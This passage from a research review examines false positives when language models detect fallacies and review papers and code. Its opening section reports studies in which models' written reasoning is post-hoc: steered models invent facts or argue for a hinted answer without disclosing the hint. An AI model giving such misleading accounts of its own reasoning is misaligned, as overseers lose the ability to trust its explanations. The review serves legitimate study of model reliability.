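A model can also have effectively decided on its verdict before it writes out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict the answers of five small models from the models' internal activity just before reasoning began. On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, the predictions had an AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, where reasoning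 improved accuracy most, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88, so the answers seem to have depended more on the reasoning.

The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the opposite answer. Some models invented facts to support the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers also tested a reasoning model, which rarely changed its answer, so these results may not apply equally to models trained to reason at length.

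Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found early decisions in reasoning models. Before a model had written any reasoning, they could sometimes predict whether it would call an external tool. Altering the model's internal activity changed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

A model's written reasoning may also omit something in the prompt that influenced its answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes models that argue for an answer hinted at in the question without acknowledging the hint. A model told that a sentence contains an error could likewise write a plausible objection without mentioning what it was told.

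Changing one part of the task at a time is therefore a better test than counting objections. Researchers could shorten the list of fallacies, specify an everyday standard or state a missing premise, and see which sound texts the model stops flagging. If Claude still flagged the flat-board sentence with only one fallacy on the list, the other thirteen could not be the reason, even if its written reasoning had discussed them all when they were listed.

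## Reasoning models as critics of real arguments

A fallacy benchmark gives a model one short text and one question. A model reviewing a whole paper or program must choose which passages to question, and it can raise any number of objections. Nobody counts all the sound inferences in a paper, so studies of such reviews can't report a false-positive rate in the sense used so far. Most report the precision of the criticisms, or recall on errors known in advance.

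Models released since mid-2025 seem to do far better on both measures than earlier ones. Few studies compare reasoning with non-reasoning models, and these show little sign that reasoning raises the share of criticisms that are false.

### Errors in scientific papers

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested ten models on SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Each model had to list every error it found, with its location. A criticism counted as correct only if it matched one of the 91. The last column below is a rough calculation from precision and recall.

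| Model | Reasoning | Precision | Recall | False criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 6.1% | 21.1% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 3.1% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 2.8% | 6.0% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | Yes | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | No | 3.2% | 5.8% | 1.9 |

OpenAI's o3 made more false criticisms per paper than GPT-4.1, but it found over three times as many real errors, so its precision was higher. Claude 3.7 was the only one of these models tested both with and without extended thinking, and it did about equally badly each way. DeepSeek's R1 had a recall of 14.8% on 48 errors that a reader could spot from the text alone, compared with 1.9% for V3. Recall alone doesn't show whether R1 also made more false criticisms.

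One of o3's false criticisms concerned a chemistry paper that gave the best acid concentration as 0.006–0.016 M but used 0.2 M in its experiments. The model called this a contradiction, but the lower figure was the concentration in the final mixture and the higher one was that of the acid before the chemists added it. The paper never spelled out the dilution calculation, and o3 didn't work it out.

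SPOT's precision figures may be too low, because published papers contain many errors that nobody has acknowledged. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. They examined 316 of its criticisms by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker's recall was 60% on 90 planted errors. However, when experts reviewed o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's criticisms of two SPOT papers, they found only one real error missing from the benchmark's list, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Unlisted errors therefore probably don't explain most of the gap between 6% and 83%.

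Recall on SPOT has since risen. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of its errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper among several reviewing agents, found 89.7%. The researchers compare the tool's result with the 21.1% in the table, but that figure covers every type of error. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6% when given four attempts. The researchers don't report the tool's precision.

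Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 outside scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and AI wrote the others.

| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct |
|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
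| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% |

The AI reviewers were wrong about twice as often as the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. A recurring weakness was inflating minor issues, which sounds like overanalysis. The study didn't compare the same models with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning was the cause. Some of the judgements are debatable, since two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time.

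Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested newer models by planting 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They also ran each reviewer on the unaltered preprints and checked whether the resulting criticisms were false. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5 with two prompts and for Skepthical, their own system, which combines several models with software for checking mathematics, numbers and citations.

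| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Criticisms false, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Criticisms false, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

On the machine-learning papers, the detailed prompt lowered the number of false criticisms from 12 to 9 but raised their share of the total, because the total fell from 131 to 69. Most of the criticisms it removed were general ones, which are rarely wrong. Criticisms of mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general criticisms.

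The reviewers do better in these figures than in Kim and colleagues'. Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clear-cut criticisms and put doubtful ones in a separate "ambiguous" category. Language models and software judged the criticisms, and Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical ones, which may have favoured Skepthical. Skepthical raised about seven criticisms per paper even on unaltered astrophysics papers. A yes/no verdict on a whole paper would therefore mean little, because a careful reviewer can find something wrong with almost any paper.

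Finding a wrong number or a broken equation is also different from noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested the second skill, which is much closer to fallacy detection. They edited 133 sound papers so that the conclusions no longer followed from the results, for example by turning a claim about correlation into a claim about cause, and compared each system's reviews of the sound and faulty versions. The faulty logic had no significant effect on the reviews' tone, their scores or how much they discussed soundness, whether or not the system used a reasoning model.

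The systems tested there used older models such as GPT-4.1, and the study measured average changes in the reviews, not whether a particular review mentioned the flaw. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that a model with high precision on equations will judge inferences equally well. There seem to be no comparable precision and recall figures for essays and debates.

### Code review

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an early paper on model critics, introduced a model called CriticGPT. Contractors rated whether each critique caught a planted bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Long critiques tended to catch more bugs because they raised more points.

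OpenAI's later code reviewer gives up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure is only a rough measure of precision, since a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

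They also varied how much computation the reviewer could spend on each review. A small budget caught many of the serious bugs, and a larger one mostly reduced false alarms, which is the opposite of what overanalysis predicts. But the post gives no figures for the false alarms, and the test covered only problems people had already confirmed, so it can't show whether any extra objections from a longer review would be right.

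A replication of Jin and Chen's code-review study shows how much wrong labels can distort false-positive rates. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six newer models the same programs and prompts. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs originally labeled correct. Farrag then removed doubtful programs and checked the remaining disputes against the written requirements. This uncovered defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit of the labels. With the corrected labels, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs when given the full prompt and 3.7% when asked for a verdict alone. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs with either prompt.

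Many of the apparent false positives were therefore real bugs, and mislabeled sentences could have inflated SmartyPat's rates in the same way.

Low error rates like these aren't universal. Farrag cites a 2026 test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, although all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Farrag also cites a 2025 benchmark on which reasoning models were better than non-reasoning models at judging code.

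Reviewing changes to large software projects is harder still. *SWR-Bench* (2025) reports a best overall F1 of 19% among models with and without reasoning training. It also examines 100 false alarms from a reviewer based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of which came from misunderstanding the code. In 13% of cases, the model lacked knowledge of the project's own conventions. More context would probably help with such errors. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught a greater number of serious bugs, with fewer false alarms, when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code.

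### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an editor uses a model with 98% recall to check 1,000 arguments, 100 of which are fallacious. The model correctly flags 98 of the fallacious arguments. If its false-positive rate is 14%, about that of DeepSeek V3 on SmartyPat-Bench, it also flags 126 of the 900 sound arguments, so its precision is 98/224, or 44%. If the rate is 34%, close to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, it flags 306 sound arguments and its precision falls to 24%.

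The next table varies the number of fallacious arguments while keeping the same recall and false-positive rates.

| Fallacious arguments per 1,000 | Precision, 14% false-positive rate | Precision, 34% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 88% | 74% |
| 100 | 44% | 24% |
| 10 | 7% | 3% |

Benchmarks often resemble the top row, since about half their texts are fallacious. Nobody knows the proportion in ordinary writing, though it surely varies between a peer-reviewed journal and a comment thread. When an editor uses a model that looks adequate on a balanced test, most of the fallacies it flags could be false positives.

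A verdict of "no fallacy" is much more trustworthy in the editor's case. With a 14% false-positive rate, the model passes 776 arguments, of which only 2 are fallacious. But this depends on the 98% recall, which models achieved on obvious fallacies such as the Reddit jokes. The model would miss more fallacies if they were subtler.

In the editor's case, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.2% for nine out of ten flags to be right. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning lowered recall in other detection tasks when the false-positive rate was capped at a similar level, 1%.

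Results are better for code review. If 10 of every 100 programs are faulty, Farrag's corrected rates imply a precision of about 75% when the model gives only a verdict and 65% when it must also explain and fix the fault. Requiring the explanation and fix adds about two false rejections per 100 programs, but it also produces about nine fixes that pass the tests.

### Changing the question

The simplest safeguard is to ask a neutral question that allows "no fallacy" as an answer. Singh's prompt tests suggest that the prompt should also explain what counts as sound, for example with the instruction "Answer 'no fallacy' if the reasons give the conclusion reasonable support, even if exceptions are possible." Ozeki and colleagues' success with an instruction to use everyday standards also supports this. Nobody seems to have tested such a prompt on fallacies with reasoning switched on and off.

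Singh and colleagues' models flagged hard negatives more readily, relative to ordinary comments, when they had to name a fallacy than when they only had to say whether there was one. Asking whether there is a fallacy before asking which one might therefore reduce false positives on hard negatives. But the experiment asked the two questions separately and didn't test a procedure in which only the arguments flagged by the first question go on to the second.

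If a single prompt asks whether an argument contains a fallacy and which one, a reasoning model can consider the list of fallacies before it decides whether there is one. Asking which one only after the model answers "yes" avoids this.

### Requiring evidence for each flag

A model could also be required to quote the inference it objects to and state what support is missing. The flat-board advice doesn't draw a conclusion from a reason, so the model would have no inference to quote. For the claim that a homeopathic pill cured a cold, the model could quote the step from "I took the pill" to "the pill worked" and point out that colds usually clear up anyway.

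Kim and colleagues required their AI reviewers to support every criticism with quotations from the paper, its code or other sources. Scientists still judged 14% to 18% of the criticisms incorrect. We can't tell whether the requirement helped without a version of the study that left it out.

Asking a model for an explanation and a fix could even do harm, since it slightly raised false rejections in Farrag's replication. A model asked for missing support may also demand support that the argument doesn't need. Jin and Chen describe a similar problem in code review, where models sometimes rejected correct programs for being too slow when the requirement didn't mention speed, or for failing to handle extreme cases that it didn't cover.

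The better reason to ask for evidence is that it makes a flag easier to check. If a model quotes the inference and names the gap, the reader can quickly see whether the writer made that inference and whether the gap matters, instead of searching the whole text for what prompted a bare verdict of "hasty generalisation". When Farrag's models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests, which gave the programmer something concrete to try. No study seems to have measured whether quotations save time or improve decisions when people check alleged fallacies.

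### A second pass that defends the argument

In a second pass, the model would receive its own criticism and make the best case that the argument is sound, keeping the flag only if that case fails. Several automated paper reviewers already do something similar. In Bianchi and colleagues' checker, a second call to GPT-5 re-examines each alleged mistake and removes those it considers false. The checker's 83.2% precision covers only the mistakes that remained. Without the precision before this step, we can't tell how much the second call contributed.

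The AAAI conference produced an AI review, using a process that included a self-critique stage, for each of 22,977 papers submitted to its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But they also considered the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22). Self-critique evidently didn't remove these problems, though it may have reduced them.

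Results from Shen and Yao and from Chegini and colleagues suggest that a model gains little from simply reconsidering its own verdict. A second pass is more promising when it adds new evidence, such as a test result. But even in code review, when Farrag reran Jin and Chen's test-based filter with newer models, it reversed only 62 of 195 false rejections.

Using a different model for the defence might reduce shared mistakes, but different models also tend to raise the same objections. In Kim and colleagues' study, about 21% of pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made essentially the same point, compared with 3% for pairs from human reviewers. A criticism can also be correct even if no human reviewer made it. Scientists judged 81.8% of such AI criticisms to be correct, compared with 84.4% of the other AI criticisms.

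Any test of a defending pass should count the correct flags it removes as well as the false ones. Suppose the pass removes 60% of false flags and 10% of correct ones. In the editor's example with a 34% false-positive rate, about 122 false flags and 88 correct ones would remain. Precision would rise from 24% to 42%, but the model would miss 12 fallacies instead of 2.

### Setting a threshold with hard negatives

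A more direct way to limit false positives is to raise the threshold, as Chegini and colleagues did, but to set it using sound arguments like those the model will evaluate. Someone checking opinion columns could collect sound appeals to experts, reasonable predictions and fair doubts about a source's motives, then choose a threshold that few of them exceed. A separate set of fallacious arguments would show how much the higher threshold lowers recall.

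Confirming a low false-positive rate requires many examples. If a model flags none of 300 sound arguments, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples). With 150, the number in Singh's test, it could be 2%. The examples used to check the rate must also be different from those used to choose the threshold, or the measured rate will be too low.

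Testing only on hard negatives would misrepresent everyday performance, because most sound text isn't so easily mistaken for a fallacy. Hard negatives help find a model's weak points, but a random sample of the user's own texts gives a better estimate of the overall rate. The procedure has not been tested on fallacies, with or without averaging the scores from reasoning on and off.

Users without access to label probabilities can adjust the threshold more crudely through instructions. Trębacz and colleagues could have their reviewer report only the most critical and certain problems or share as many findings as possible, with the expected tradeoff between precision and recall. A similar instruction for fallacies would need to be tested on the same examples, since what the model reports as certain may be wrong.

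### Human review

Human review works best when the number of flags is manageable. In the editor's example, a person would have to check 224 flags with the lower false-positive rate and 404 with the higher one. Running more models adds to the flags. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, but the study didn't count false criticisms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time. Ten runs would leave someone with about 100 issues to read for one critical error.

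The person checking a criticism has to know the subject. To see that o3 was wrong about the acid, they need to understand how the chemists prepared the mixture, and to judge an appeal to Maria Lind, they need to know who she is. People also make false criticisms, as the 79.1% for the lowest-rated human reviewers shows. Jayaram and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has already adopted a mistaken AI criticism may defend it to protect their own authority.

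At AAAI, the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and people made all the decisions. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered the survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation. This limits both the damage from false criticisms and the benefit of correct ones. The survey can't show whether the AI reviews made the final decisions better or worse.

### When false alarms are cheap and when they are costly

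Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a comment is worth showing to a programmer, and it applies equally well to fallacies. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the benefit of a correct flag, V the cost of checking any flag and F the extra harm from a false one. Showing the flag is worthwhile if

pB − V − (1 − p)F > 0

which is the same as

p > (V + F) / (B + F)

Suppose a correct flag is worth 30 minutes of an author's time, checking any flag takes 2 minutes, and a false flag wastes one more minute. A flag is then worth showing if it has at least a 10% chance of being right. Suppose a teacher uses the same model to mark essays, and a false flag does harm equivalent to 100 minutes through a lower mark and an appeal. The flag would then need at least a 78% chance of being right. A precision of 24% would therefore be enough for the author, but 44% would be far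 too low for the teacher.

Authors seem to tolerate false alarms. Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Over 90% of survey respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, although only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely factual. About 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found substantial gaps in their theory. The survey received 857 responses for more than 4,700 submissions, so satisfied authors may be over-represented.

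These authors were experts who could dismiss a bad criticism of their own proof. A student might respond to one by deleting a sound appeal to an expert or hedging a well-supported conclusion. Farrag found that some of the models' proposed edits to programs that were already correct introduced failures, and a needless revision could also damage a good argument. For drafts, it makes sense to present flags as questions, such as "What makes this person an expert on ice sheets?", which the writer can answer or ignore.

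In moderation, the person harmed by a false alarm is usually not the one who chose the tool. Singh warns that false positives could lead to over-censorship of legitimate discussion. With a false-positive rate of 14%, a site that automatically hid flagged comments would hide about one in seven sound ones. Someone whose comment disappears may have no chance to reply, and other readers never see the argument. None of the fallacy detectors described here has shown a low enough false-positive rate on realistic hard negatives to justify hiding comments automatically. A site could still use one to choose which comments a moderator reads first, as long as a flag has no effect until the moderator agrees.

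The same problem arises in grading, where a mark also looks authoritative. The model graders in *QEDBENCH* took marks off solutions that correctly showed the question to be false, and a student's unusual but sound essay could lose marks in the same way. A teacher could reread the passages a model flags, but would need to judge the argument before letting any flag affect the mark.

Developers can sometimes accept many false alarms because no person has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues allow the automated checks used to train code-writing models to be over-sensitive, since catching mistakes matters more there. They don't use the same checker for human-facing review, and they warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such checks may become overly cautious. A model trained to write essays that never trigger a fallacy detector could similarly learn to avoid citing experts or making predictions,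 even when these are justified.
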